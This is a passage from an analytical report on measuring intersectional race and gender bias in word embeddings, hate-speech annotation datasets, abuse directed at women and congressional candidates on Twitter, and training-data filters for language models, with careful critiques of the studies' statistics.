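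### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017. They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair one concept with another. The auditor chooses two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as white women's and Black women's first names, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each name *w* gets a score:

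s(*w*) = mean cos(*w*, *a*) − mean cos(*w*, *b*)

The first mean covers all the words *a* in set *A*, and the second all the words *b* in set *B*. A positive score means that the name lies closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the two sets of names:

*d* = (mean s over *X* − mean s over *Y*) / standard deviation of s over all the names

Suppose two white women's names score 0.08 and 0.04, and two Black women's names score 0.01 and −0.03. The means differ by 0.07 and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.040, so *d* is about 1.7. If every score were ten times smaller, *d* would be the same, because it measures how cleanly the two sets of names separate rather than how far apart they are. With sets of equal size, *d* cannot exceed 2.

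To test for significance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the names into two new sets and counts how often the shuffled sets differ more than the original ones. This accounts for chance in the choice of names but not in the corpus, where a handful of articles about one person may have shaped the vector of a rare name.

### Names and sentences

GloVe and Word2Vec give each word one fixed vector and have no separate vector for the phrase "Black woman", which makes it hard to represent. The vector for "black" blends its uses for people, coffee and cars, and the vector for "woman" blends references to women of every race.

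Researchers usually use first names to stand in for groups such as Black women. In *Unequal Representations*, Lepori (2020) used them to test whether Black women's names lie further from words for women than white women's names do. He took ten names for each group and ten words associated with women, and calculated the similarity of every pair. He then correlated the results with two idealised patterns, one that groups the female words with the Black women's names and one that groups them with the white women's names.

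Across 100 such draws, in a GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia and news, the correlation was 0.67 for the pattern with white women's names and 0.09 for the pattern with Black women's names. In a similar comparison between Black women and Black men, words for Black identity fitted the men's names better, with a correlation of 0.30 compared with 0.17 for the women's names. Lepori concluded that the embedding represents Black women as less feminine than white women and less Black than Black men.

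This result fits the idea that writers picture a woman as white and a Black person as a man, but there are more ordinary explanations. The words for Black identity were "Black", "Africa" and the names of ten countries. News stories about countries are often about politics or sport, where men's names are more common. Black women's names may also be rarer in the corpus than white women's, and so have weaker associations with everything. One way to help settle this would have been to test whether Black men's names lie further from words for men than white men's names do.

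Newer models can represent the phrase itself. BERT, which Google released in 2018, calculates a word's vector from the sentence around it each time, so a researcher can enter "The Black woman is here" and take the vector of "Black" or "woman". Lepori found both results again with such sentences, though the differences were much smaller (0.11 against 0.05, and 0.29 against 0.25). Names worked poorly in BERT. Female words were more closely associated with Black men's names than with Black women's, although among white names they were closer to the women's, as expected.

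Another drawback of BERT for a corpus audit is that its vectors come from the books and Wikipedia articles Google trained it on. Someone auditing a newspaper archive would have to train the model further on the archive, which takes far more computing than training a GloVe embedding from scratch.

### White men and Black women

A WEAT compares only two groups, so an intersectional audit needs several. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, ran five of the six comparisons in the two-by-two table, using names and words for pleasant and unpleasant things. The effect sizes below are for names without a surrounding sentence. A positive number means the first group's names lie closer to the pleasant words.

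| Comparison | GloVe | GPT-2 (small version) |
|---|---|---|
| White men with Black men | 1.06 | 1.43 |
| White women with Black women | 1.19 | 1.07 |
| White men with white women | −0.22 | 1.06 |
| Black men with Black women | −0.63 | 0.70 |
| White men with Black women | 0.48 | 1.64 |

In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, women's names and Black people's names are associated more with the unpleasant words, and the widest gap is between the names of white men and Black women. In GloVe, women's names are associated more with the pleasant words. This offsets part of the racial gap for Black women, whose names are closer to white men's names than Black men's names are.

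Tan and Celis stress that, across the seven models they tested, the significant gaps between white men and Black women were generally larger than the corresponding gaps by race or gender alone. They concluded that Black women suffer more bias than Black people or women overall. But racial and gender biases that simply add together would produce the same pattern. The effect sizes can't show whether the biases also interact, because effect sizes can't be meaningfully added. In GPT-2, the racial gap among men and the gender gap among white people sum to 2.49, which exceeds the maximum possible effect size. Testing for an interaction would have been possible with each of the four groups' average scores before division by the standard deviation. The researchers acknowledge that they have not determined how race and gender interact.

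Their evidence that race mattered more than gender is better. Comparing white men with Black men gave nine significant results across the models, and comparing white men with white women gave two. But the results depended heavily on which vector they used. They found a significant bias in the vector of the name or the vector of the whole sentence in 93 cases, but in both vectors in only 35 of those.

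### Adding vectors together

Another way to represent Black women is to add the vector for a racial term to the vector for "woman". Nelson (2021) did this in *Leveraging the alignment between machine learning and intersectionality*, using an embedding trained on just over 400 first-person narratives from the nineteenth-century American South, many of them by people who had escaped or outlived slavery. White women wrote 41 of the narratives, white men wrote 89, and Black women wrote 48. The other 243 were by Black men or about Black people.

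Nelson measured how close each of the four groups was to words for politics, the economy, culture and the home. Culture words, such as "refinement" and "talent", mainly separated white people from Black people, and domestic words mainly separated women from men. In a further comparison, Black men were closer to words for authority than white women were, although white women held real authority over Black men. The corpus is weighted towards writing by opponents of slavery, so the association between white people and culture does not come only from slavery's defenders.

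Nelson's *measuring intersectionality*, the code published with the study, uses 40 more embeddings to account for chance variation in which sentences the corpus contains. Each is trained on a random sample of the sentences, drawn with replacement. If a gap keeps the same sign in nearly all of these embeddings, it probably does not depend on a few passages.

Adding vectors has a cost, which an example from an earlier talk makes visible. Nelson (2020) gave the similarity of each group to the word "dainty":

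| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **White** | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| **Black** | 0.11 | 0.26 |

The racial gap is 0.14 among both men and women, so the interaction is zero. The method makes a result like this likely whatever the narratives contain. If *r* is the vector for the racial term, *g* the vector for the gender term and *t* the vector for "dainty", scaled to length 1, then

cos(*r* + *g*, *t*) = (*r*·*t* + *g*·*t*) / |*r* + *g*|

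Here *r*·*t* is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. The numerator is one term for race plus one for gender, so an interaction can come only from differences in the length |*r* + *g*|, which are unrelated to daintiness. If writers used a word for Black women but not for Black men or white women, the sum would have no separate term for that pattern.

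This is hard to reconcile with Nelson's argument that intersectionality is more than an interaction effect and that machine learning suits it better than regression does. The study's closest thing to an intersectional finding came from combining the vectors with close reading. In an 1826 text, a Black woman's "industry" earned her more than four hundred dollars, while in a 1919 text, a white mother's "industry" lay in running her household. The embedding has only one vector for "industry", so it takes a reader to notice the difference between paid work and housekeeping. Reading also turned up an 1857 narrative by a white woman posing as a Black woman.

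Kantharaju and Schmer-Galunder (2022), in *Extracting Associations of Intersectional Identities with Discourse about Institution from Nigeria*, applied the method to gender and wealth in about 31 million tweets. They used a list of words for each attribute, added the vectors of every possible pair, such as "woman" and "poor", and averaged the sums. The result equals the average of the first list plus the average of the second, so pairing the words adds no information.

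Poor women were closest to domestic words, and poor men were closest to economic and political ones. Kantharaju and Schmer-Galunder call these associations intersectional, but separate effects of gender and wealth would also place poor women closest to domestic words. The poor were closer than the rich to all three kinds of words, among both women and men, and women were closer than men to domestic words at both levels of wealth. The word lists are also doubtful, since they use "cheap" and "inexpensive" to represent poor people and "luxury" to represent rich people, though these words usually describe goods.

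### FISE in five steps

Instead of giving a group its own vector, researchers can sort words along an axis between two opposites. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans built axes such as rich–poor from the differences between word vectors, and used them to study ideas of class in books from 100 years. Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, cross two axes. Their procedure, Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction (FISE), has five steps:

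1. The researchers choose the words to sort and a list of words for each group. Their main study sorts 100 adjectives for personality traits, half of them very positive and half very negative. Each group has 12 words, such as "rich", "wealthy" and "affluent".
2. They calculate the cosine similarity between each trait and each group word, and average it over the group's list.
3. They subtract the average for one group from the average for its opposite, for example women from men. The difference is the trait's position on the gender axis. They do the same for race and class.
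4. They cross two axes, so that each trait becomes a point in a plane with four quadrants.
5. They count the traits in each quadrant and compare their qualities, such as how positive they are.

Suppose "gentle" has an average similarity of 0.30 with words for men, 0.33 with words for women, 0.25 with words for white people and 0.21 with words for Black people. Its position is −0.03 on the gender axis and +0.04 on the race axis, which puts it in the white women's quadrant.

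The plane works like the one for adjectives in the Caribbean newspapers, but uses cosine similarity instead of PMI. It has the same weakness, which is that no step specifically uses text about Black women. Traits could appear in the quadrant for Black women even if the corpus had no sentences about them, as long as those traits were associated separately with women and with Black people.

### 59% and 5%

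In a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, 59 of the 100 traits fell into the white men's quadrant and 5 into the Black women's. These figures are shares of 100 chosen adjectives in one embedding, and Charlesworth and colleagues got very different shares from five other embeddings. A Northwestern University press release, *Kellogg study suggests that some intersectional groups are more represented than others*, presents the GloVe figures as shares of the traits "in the English language".

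The last column of the table shows how many traits Black women would get if a trait's side on the gender axis were independent of its side on the race axis.

| Embedding | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Black women, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 59% | 6% | 30% | 5% | 3.9% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 46% | 10% | 21% | 23% | 14.5% |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 40% | 15% | 24% | 21% | 16.2% |
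| BERT, first part of each group word, in a sentence | 26% | 7% | 61% | 6% | 8.7% |
| BERT, whole group words, in a sentence | 35% | 2% | 56% | 7% | 5.7% |
| BERT, whole group words, no sentence | 27% | 9% | 45% | 19% | 17.9% |

In the Common Crawl embedding, 35% of the traits are associated with women of both races and 11% with Black people of both genders. If race and gender were independent, Black women would have 0.35 × 0.11, or 3.9%, of the traits. Their actual share is 5%, about one trait more. This low share therefore reflects two separate imbalances, a large one by race and a smaller one by gender, and is not evidence that Black women are underrepresented on the web beyond that.

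In the Wikipedia embedding, 23% of the traits are associated with Black women. This is a larger share than for white women or Black men, and well above the 14.5% expected if the race and gender associations were independent. Traits associated with women in this embedding also tended to be associated with Black people. fastText, a different program trained on Wikipedia, gave nearly the same share for Black women, so the difference from Common Crawl probably comes more from the text than the software. In BERT, white women have the largest share by all three methods.

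The counts also depend on where each axis has its zero, because a trait counts as white however slightly it leans that way. The list for white people includes nationalities such as "American", and a frequent word may lie closer to most adjectives than a rare one does, whatever writers think of the people it describes. That would push nearly all the traits to one side, and in the Common Crawl embedding 89% of them are on the white side. The traits in the white men's quadrant are also about five times as common in English as those in the Black women's quadrant. Charlesworth and colleagues see this as a sign of the dominant groups' strong influence on everyday language, but it could equally be a side effect of word frequency.

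The researchers therefore rescaled the axes, which spread the traits more evenly, and then compared the share of positive traits in each quadrant. Class made the largest difference. For rich white people, 78% of the traits were positive, compared with 21% for poor Black people. The differences were small when the groups were defined by race and gender, at 56% for white men, 50% for white women, 48% for Black women and 43% for Black men. Each quadrant had about 25 traits, so a single trait changes these figures by about 4 points.

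### Checking FISE against real occupations

Nobody knows which groups are really kinder, so Charlesworth and colleagues tested FISE on 143 occupations, for which US labour statistics give the race and gender of the workforce. The embedding associated 59% of the occupations with white men, compared with 48% in the statistics. The figures were 20% and 37% for white women, and 9% and 5% for Black women. The researchers treat the two distributions as matching because the difference was not significant, but the p-value of 0.06 was only just above the threshold.

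For individual occupations, FISE identified the right combination of race and gender 57% of the time, which the researchers report as no better than chance. Their test statistic implies that they took chance to be 50%, which is too high for a choice among four quadrants. Assigning occupations at random, in the proportions FISE produced, would be right about 37% of the time. A fairer baseline is to answer "white men" every time, which would be right 48% of the time, slightly less often than FISE.

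Among occupations with a clear majority, for example more than 70% or less than 30% women, the hit rate rose to 69%, significantly above 50%. Judging by the statistics, only about 42 occupations qualified. The labels also need careful interpretation. An occupation counted as white only if the white share of its workers exceeded the Black share by more than 50 percentage points, so one with 70% white and 25% Black workers would count as Black.

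Charlesworth and colleagues concede that crossing two separately built axes may be the wrong approach if intersectionality is more than the sum of its parts. They reply that FISE gave broadly similar results with BERT, where a sentence such as "This is a rich Black woman" names all the attributes together. The results are fairly similar for race and class, but for race and gender, white men rank first in all three fixed-vector embeddings and white women rank first in all three versions of BERT.

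The reply also has a more serious problem, because its method averages out any interaction between class and race or gender. To place "kind" on the class axis in BERT, the researchers calculated the difference between rich and poor separately for white men, Black men, white women and Black women, and then averaged the four results. An interaction would have made the four results differ, so comparing them would have answered the objection directly.

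### Associations that neither parent group has

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, looked for words associated with Black women but not with women or Black people in general. They call these associations emergent, and FISE is likely to miss them. They represented each group by 12 names, such as Aisha and Keisha for Black women, in the GloVe embedding trained on Common Crawl.

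First they compared Black women's names with those of every other group. If a word lay closer to the Black women's names by more than a set threshold in any comparison, they counted it as associated with Black women. They then compared women with men and Black people with white people, and removed the words that passed the threshold there. The rest were emergent. (The formula in their appendix, read literally, would remove nothing, because it joins the lists of survivors instead of taking the words they share.)

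A word can pass this test even if race and gender don't interact. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a word leans towards women by 0.3 and towards Black people by 0.3. If the two add up, the word leans towards Black women by 0.6 in a comparison with white men, so it is listed. It isn't removed, because each 0.3 is below the threshold, and it therefore counts as emergent.

To check the method, Guo and Caliskan used stereotypes that people had written down for a 2013 psychological study. The list of 98 words included nine emergent stereotypes of Black women, among them "aggressive", "confident" and "unfeminine". The method classified 84.7% of the words correctly. The researchers compared this with a chance rate of 9.2%, which is just the nine words' share of the list. A program that labeled every word "not emergent" would classify the other 89 words correctly, for an accuracy of 90.8%.

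An accuracy of 84.7% on 98 words means the method made 15 mistakes. Even if it found all nine emergent words, it wrongly flagged 15 others, so at most 9 of 24 flagged words (38%) were correct. For Mexican American women, it classified 65.3% of the words correctly, while answering "not emergent" every time would have scored 93.9%. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same 98 words, which inflates the results. A flagged word is therefore at most a reason to check the text.

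Guo and Caliskan also adapted WEAT to models in which a word's vector changes with the sentence. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) takes sentences from Reddit comments that contain the names and attribute words, and repeats WEAT for 10,000 random combinations of them. It then averages the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The result measures associations in the model more than in the Reddit comments, because the model learned its vectors from other text.

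They concluded that the biases against Black and Mexican American women were the strongest. In ELMo, a model from 2018, the test comparing Black women with white men gave an effect size of 1.24, while three tests of race alone gave between 0.11 and 0.49. However, the race tests used pleasant and unpleasant words, while the intersectional test used stereotypes of Black women and of white men, which should separate those two groups far better.

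Their supplementary tests use the same pleasant and unpleasant words for every pair of groups, and give different results from the main tests. In ELMo, Black women's names were closer to the pleasant words than white men's names were (effect size 0.35), while Black men's names were further from them than white men's (0.57). In BERT, both groups' names were further from the pleasant words than white men's, with an effect size of only 0.10 for Black women and 0.40 for Black men. The adjectives in the Caribbean newspapers were also least positive for non-white men.

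### Older models and newer tests

GloVe dates from 2014; ELMo, BERT and the first GPT from 2018; and GPT-2 from 2019. Results from these models are therefore weak evidence about the language models people use today. The age of a model matters less for auditing a corpus, because the embedding is only the measuring instrument. Charlesworth and colleagues defend fixed-vector embeddings on the grounds that researchers can easily train them on fairly small collections of text, such as the newspapers of one decade, and can see what went into them.

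Researchers still use these tests, although newer models have replaced the ones they were designed for. *Invisible Influences* (2026), a study of intersectional bias in large language models, uses CEAT and intersectional versions of WEAT for single words and for sentences. It also reports that about half of the sentences in its dataset contain implicit intersectional bias. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias* (2026) examines how useful embeddings remain after researchers reduce their intersectional bias with a psychological model that describes stereotypes by warmth and competence.

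Other researchers have reconsidered what "intersectional" should mean in such work. *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (2025) sets out a framework for applying intersectionality in machine learning and assesses how well published research fits it.

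## Abuse and hate-speech data from social media

Companies and researchers use hand-labelled posts to train software that detects online abuse. An auditor can ask whose writing the annotators label as abusive, or who receives the abuse. These questions need separate answers because they concern different people and harms. If annotators wrongly label a Black man's tweet as hateful, software trained on their labels may remove posts like his. A Black woman who receives threats may stop posting or give up politics.

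### Whose tweets annotators call hateful

In *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) examined whose tweets are labelled abusive or hateful. They took a public dataset of 99,996 tweets labelled by crowdworkers and removed 8,045 duplicates. The dataset defines abusive language as rude or hurtful language that uses profanity, and hate speech as language expressing hatred towards a person or group.

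The dataset does not record who wrote the tweets, so the researchers inferred the writers' race, gender and political party from the wording. For race, they used an existing model of African American and white English, built from 59.2 million tweets matched with census data. For gender and party, they trained their own classifiers on other public tweets, with 69 to 73% accuracy. The label "African American male" therefore means that a tweet's language resembles that of African American men.

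Annotators labelled tweets in African American English abusive far more often than tweets in white English, and gender made little difference. Gender mattered more for the hateful label. Annotators applied it to tweets classified as African American and male far more often than to the rest, but to those classified as African American and female only slightly more often than to tweets in white English. This pattern held when the researchers resampled the data 1,000 times to allow for chance.

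They then used logistic regression, which models the odds of a label:

log odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × African American + *b*₂ × male + *b*₃ × (African American and male)

Each attribute is 1 if it applies and 0 if not. The last term is the interaction on the ratio scale. If *b*₃ is zero, being African American multiplies the odds of a hateful label by the same number for men and women. A second version of the model also controlled for party, because annotators might object to a tweet's politics.

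African American language raised the likelihood of an abusive label by up to 3.7 times, and African American male language raised the likelihood of a hateful label by up to 77%. Because the paper shows its estimates only in a chart, it is unclear whether the 77% compares African American men with everyone else or is the interaction term alone. The two would be similar because the other three groups hardly differ. The researchers call the intersectional effect small and warn that errors in the inferred attributes could affect it.

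Random errors would usually make the effect look smaller than it is. A worse problem is that the classifiers base their labels on the same words as the annotators. If a gender classifier has learned to associate swearing or talk of fighting with men, it will label an aggressive tweet "male" whoever wrote it. Annotators will also tend to label that tweet hateful, so the audit will find a link between men and hate speech that comes partly from the classifier.

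### What one axis would have shown

Suppose annotators label as hateful 4% of tweets by white men and by white women, 4.4% of tweets by African American women, and 7% of tweets by African American men. These numbers are invented but follow the pattern that Kim and colleagues found. Suppose also that African Americans wrote a tenth of the tweets and that men wrote half of the tweets from each racial group.

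An audit by race would find that annotators labeled 5.7% of African Americans' tweets hateful, compared with 4% of white people's. The auditor would report that annotators are 43% more likely to label African Americans' tweets hateful, although African American women are hardly affected. An audit by gender would find rates of 4.3% for men and 4.04% for women, and the auditor would probably dismiss the difference. White men's tweets are so numerous that the average for men hides the higher rate for African American men.

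Most early audits of these datasets compared groups along only one axis. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found evidence of systematic racial bias in the classifiers' predictions for African American English. They compared tweets only by dialect, so they could not test whether the bias affected men and women equally.

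Maronikolakis and colleagues applied their dialect and gender classifiers to three hate-speech datasets. They concluded that annotators disproportionately labelled tweets as hateful or offensive if they were in African American English, masculine, or both. But dialect and masculine language could produce this result through separate effects, without an interaction. The finding by Kim and colleagues is stronger evidence of an interaction, because the bias barely affected African American women's tweets.

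Maronikolakis and colleagues also found that language models trained on these datasets reproduced the bias. Balancing the training data so that each group supplied a similar number of examples made the models fairer by gender but not by race. Balancing does not change the labels, so if annotators have wrongly labelled many tweets in African American English as offensive, a model trained on a balanced sample will still learn those labels.

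Fitzsimons (2022), in *Intersectional Identities and Machine Learning*, also inferred race and gender from crowd-labelled tweets. Language typical of white people was the most likely to be labelled normal, while the abusive, hateful and spam labels were more often linked to other racial groups and to some combinations of race and gender.

### Dialect, context and topic

All of these audits infer identity from language, which is an imperfect indicator. The results therefore describe how annotators treat a way of writing. That is still useful to know because moderation software also processes only the text.

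Annotators usually see a tweet without the conversation around it, so they may take a joke between friends for an insult. Slurs are particularly difficult because members of the targeted group sometimes use them affectionately. According to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), attitudes towards reclaimed slurs vary within communities, and automated moderation fails to capture this variation.

One group's tweets may also be labeled hateful more often because of the topics the group writes about. Suppose annotators label 20% of tweets about the police and 5% of tweets about sport as hateful, regardless of who wrote them. If half of one group's tweets are about the police and half are about sport, 12.5% of its tweets will be labeled hateful. If 10% of another group's tweets are about the police and 90% are about sport, its rate will be 6.5%. The first group's rate is nearly twice the second's, even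 though the annotators treated both groups alike.

An auditor could match tweets by topic, as Field and colleagues matched biographies by category. An experiment would be better, because it could present the same message in different styles. In 2020, Kim and colleagues recommended an experiment and noted that there was no experimental evidence of intersectional bias in these labels.

### Who does the labelling

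Labels also depend on the annotators' backgrounds. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared annotators from the group a post targeted with annotators from outside it. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings to content targeting Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people, but lower ratings to content targeting Asians. Adding more outsiders would therefore raise toxicity ratings for some groups and lower them for others.

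*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of annotators grouped by more than one demographic trait. The researchers had 252 people in the United States and India rate the safety of 1,340 chatbot conversations. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered cheerfully. Among Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. Women and men differed by only 6 percentage points. Across all conversations, the researchers found strong combined effects of race and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. They also report that education had a different effect on Indigenous raters, but there were only ten of them.

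Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analyzed about 136,000 labels from 8,472 annotators. They paired one trait of the annotator with one trait of the target, asking, for example, whether young annotators judged posts about disabled people differently than other annotators did. They found significant differences in 900 of 1,950 pairings. When they told a language model to imitate each annotator, only 65 pairings differed significantly, so the model was a poor substitute for a varied group of people. Because the design considers only one annotator trait at a time, it can show how women rate posts about Black people but not how Black women rate them.

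In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) tested combinations of annotator traits in four datasets of harmful language. Their regression gave every annotator and every post its own baseline, so that one unusually strict annotator would not make a whole group look strict. It also shrank small or uncertain effects towards zero. They kept an effect only if its 90% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, excluded zero.

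In their hate-speech dataset, drawn from the same source as the one Giorgi and colleagues used, no single trait passed this test, but the combination of age and ideology did. Older conservatives gave lower hate ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. These opposite gaps could cancel out in an audit by age alone. The combination of race and gender did not pass, though such a strict test can miss small effects.

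The contrast with the 900 differences may come partly from the method. Giorgi and colleagues compared labels without a baseline for each annotator, and a few strict people can supply many of the labels in a small group. Maurer and colleagues did use such baselines, and they suggest this is why they failed to reproduce an earlier finding about annotator traits in another dataset.

Other recent work still considers one attribute at a time. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that annotators' ethnicity and gender each help explain why toxicity labels split into opposing groups. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) finds that white annotators and annotators of colour respond to mostly the same signs of hate speech but differ modestly.

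### Abuse received by women in public life

The best-known audit of who receives abuse is Amnesty International's *Troll Patrol* (2018), which studied tweets that mentioned 778 women in 2017. The women were British and American politicians and journalists, and the researchers took their ethnicity from public sources. More than 6,500 volunteers labelled 288,000 tweets, with several people judging each one, and three experts labelled 1,000 as a check. The company Element AI then extrapolated from these labels to all 14.5 million tweets.

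The volunteers called a tweet abusive if it broke Twitter's rules, for instance by threatening someone or repeating slurs. They called it problematic if it was hostile but might not break the rules.

| Women | Problematic | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| Black | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Asian | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| Mixed race | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Latina | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Amnesty's summary states that Black women were 84% more likely than white women to be mentioned in "abusive or problematic" tweets. In the table, the 84% figure applies only to abusive tweets. For abusive and problematic tweets combined, the rates are 11.1% for Black women and 6.8% for white women, a relative difference of 63%. The Irish news site TheJournal.ie repeated the 84% figure, but also reported that one in ten tweets mentioning Black women was abusive or problematic, compared with one in 15 for white women, which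 is a relative difference of only 50%.

Amnesty also reports that women of colour as a whole were 34% more likely than white women to be mentioned in abusive tweets. The rate varied widely among them. Asian women were as likely as white women to be mentioned in such tweets, and Latinas were less likely, but Latinas were 81% more likely than white women to receive physical threats.

The rates are shares of all mentions, so women who are mentioned more often count for more. The politicians averaged roughly five times as many mentions as the journalists, so a few prominent Black politicians could largely determine the rate for Black women. The sample also lacks tweets that Twitter or the users who posted them had deleted by March 2018. If Twitter removed racist abuse faster than other abuse, the true racial gap was wider than measured.

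Amnesty's sample included only women, so it can show a racial gap among women but not an interaction between race and gender. If the rates of abusive tweets were the same for men as for women, at 2.2% of tweets mentioning Black men and 1.2% of those mentioning white men, the racial gap would not depend on gender. If the rate were 1.2% for both groups of men, the gap would exist only among women.

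### Candidates for Congress

Studies of political candidates have since included men. In *An Unrepresentative Democracy*, Thakur, Hankerson and colleagues (2022) sampled 292 of the 2020 candidates for Congress and collected up to 400 tweets about each. Ten people coded the tweets by hand, because software may miss whom an insult is aimed at or mistake a reclaimed slur for abuse. The table gives their percentages as rates per 1,000 tweets.

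| Candidates | Any abuse | Sexist | Racist | Promoting violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men (147) | 152 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| White women (65) | 75 | 16.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Men of colour (42) | 109 | 3.4 | 22.7 | 2.1 |
| Women of colour (38) | 122 | 36.2 | 27.9 | 5.7 |

White men received the most abuse. White women received about half as much, while women of colour received slightly more than men of colour. If the gender gap among white people (77) and the race gap among men (43) were additive, women of colour would have received 152 − 77 − 43 = 32 abusive tweets per 1,000, but they received 122. The gender gap changes direction between white people and people of colour, so there is an interaction in the ratios too.

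Comparing candidates only by gender would have given about 92 abusive tweets per 1,000 for women and 143 for men. Comparing them only by race would have given about 116 for candidates of colour and 126 for white candidates. An auditor with only these figures would conclude that men receive more abuse and that race makes little difference.

How race and gender interact depends on the kind of abuse. Racist tweets reached men and women of colour at fairly similar rates, so race accounts for most of the pattern in racist abuse. Sexist tweets were more than twice as common for women of colour as for white women. The researchers' informal impression was that much of the abuse of white men was general swearing and rudeness, often in response to something they had said. ISD's *Public Figures Public Rage* (2020) similarly found that two Black senators, Cory Booker and Tim Scott, received about as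 much abuse as white men, but the abuse was more likely to be racial.

The group averages are less certain than one might expect from the number of tweets, because tweets about the same candidate tend to resemble each other and the sample has only 38 women of colour. Latinas received 163 abusive tweets per 1,000 and Asian American women 56, but the second figure is based on only four women.

A larger study of the same election supports the reversal for Black candidates. Jeong Hyun Kim's *Intersectionality in User Replies to Congressional Candidates' Tweets* (Center for American Women and Politics, Rutgers University, 2024) examined 434,599 replies to 557 House candidates. Software scored each reply for toxicity, and a regression controlled for party, incumbency and whether the seat was open. Black women received the most toxic replies, followed by white men, Black men and white women. Latinas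 and Latinos received equally toxic replies.

Kim suspects that white women received milder replies because they tweeted less about divisive subjects. Topic thus confounds comparisons of abuse received as well as of labels, though women may avoid some subjects because they expect abuse. The software could also distort the racial gap if it scores African American English as toxic, since friendly replies from a Black candidate's supporters may then look hostile. Such scoring errors would not easily explain why replies to Black women scored higher than replies to Black men.

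In *Hated More*, Thakur and Finkel (2024) used language models to classify 809,296 tweets about 1,031 candidates in the 2024 election. They counted a tweet as hate speech if it was offensive and referred to the candidate's identity. By this measure, 4% of tweets about African American women were hate speech, which was 7 times the rate for African American men, more than 3 times the rate for white women and more than 18 times the rate for white men.

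These ratios imply rates of roughly 0.6% for African American men, 1.3% for white women and 0.2% for white men. Adding the separate race and gender gaps predicts a rate of about 1.7% for African American women, well below the actual 4%. Multiplying the ratios predicts about 3.4%, much closer. The interaction is therefore large in percentage points but small in ratios, and model errors could account for the remaining difference.

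A candidate who is mentioned often can also receive a lot of abuse even if the rate is low. In the study, 0.3% of the 55,330 tweets about Kamala Harris were hate speech, or about 170 tweets. An African American woman running for Congress who was mentioned as often as the average candidate would have received about 30 such tweets.

Party complicates all of these comparisons, because 31 of the 38 women of colour in the 2020 sample were Democrats. In 2024, hate speech made up 2.2% of the tweets received by Republican women overall and 1.4% of those received by Democratic women. Among women of colour, however, Democrats received more than 19 times as much hate speech as Republicans. There are so few Republican women of colour that a handful of candidates could have produced much of this difference.

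## Web text used to train language models

Developers also use software trained on hand-labelled comments to clean the web text that language models learn from. Unfair labels can therefore affect which text about a group, or by its members, ends up in a model's training data.

### From web page to training data

Most web text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages also used to train several of the embeddings in earlier audits. Developers extract the text from each page, keep the languages they want and discard pages with too little prose. They then remove harmful and low-quality text from what remains.

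The crudest filter is a word list, which removes any text containing a listed word. Google researchers used a list from the stock-photo company Shutterstock to build the C4 corpus. Most of the listed words are sexual, and the filter ignores context, so it can remove sex education as well as pornography. A toxicity classifier instead scores each text, based on examples that people have labelled, and the developer drops text that scores above a chosen threshold.

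A developer can train a quality classifier without labeling pages by hand. The classifier learns to distinguish a sample from a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, from a sample of random web pages, and the developer drops pages that look too unlike the trusted source. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes Wikipedia from the rest of the web, which may include its subjects and dialect as well as its accuracy. OpenAI's trusted sources for GPT-3 were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

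*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models and finds eight approaches to keeping out harmful text. Three are filters. In the other five, developers used only trusted sources, chose pages by who linked to them, blacklisted websites, involved people in the selection, or applied their own safety policy. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mention no approach.

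A developer may filter its training data without saying so in its report. Anthropic describes elsewhere how it scored the harmfulness of every document in a model's training data and removed those above a threshold. It tuned the threshold using tests of harmful and harmless abilities, which would not show whether some groups lost more text than others. Outside auditors can check for such differences only when developers publish their filters.

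### Seven filters and four groups

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. They used software to find people's names, searched for each name on Wikipedia, and got the matching person's gender and origin from Wikidata. The label "Post-colonial" covers much the same people as "Transnational" does in the study of writers' biographies.

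The first row of the table gives the average number of mentions per sample, and the other rows give the share that each filter removed.

| | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
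| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
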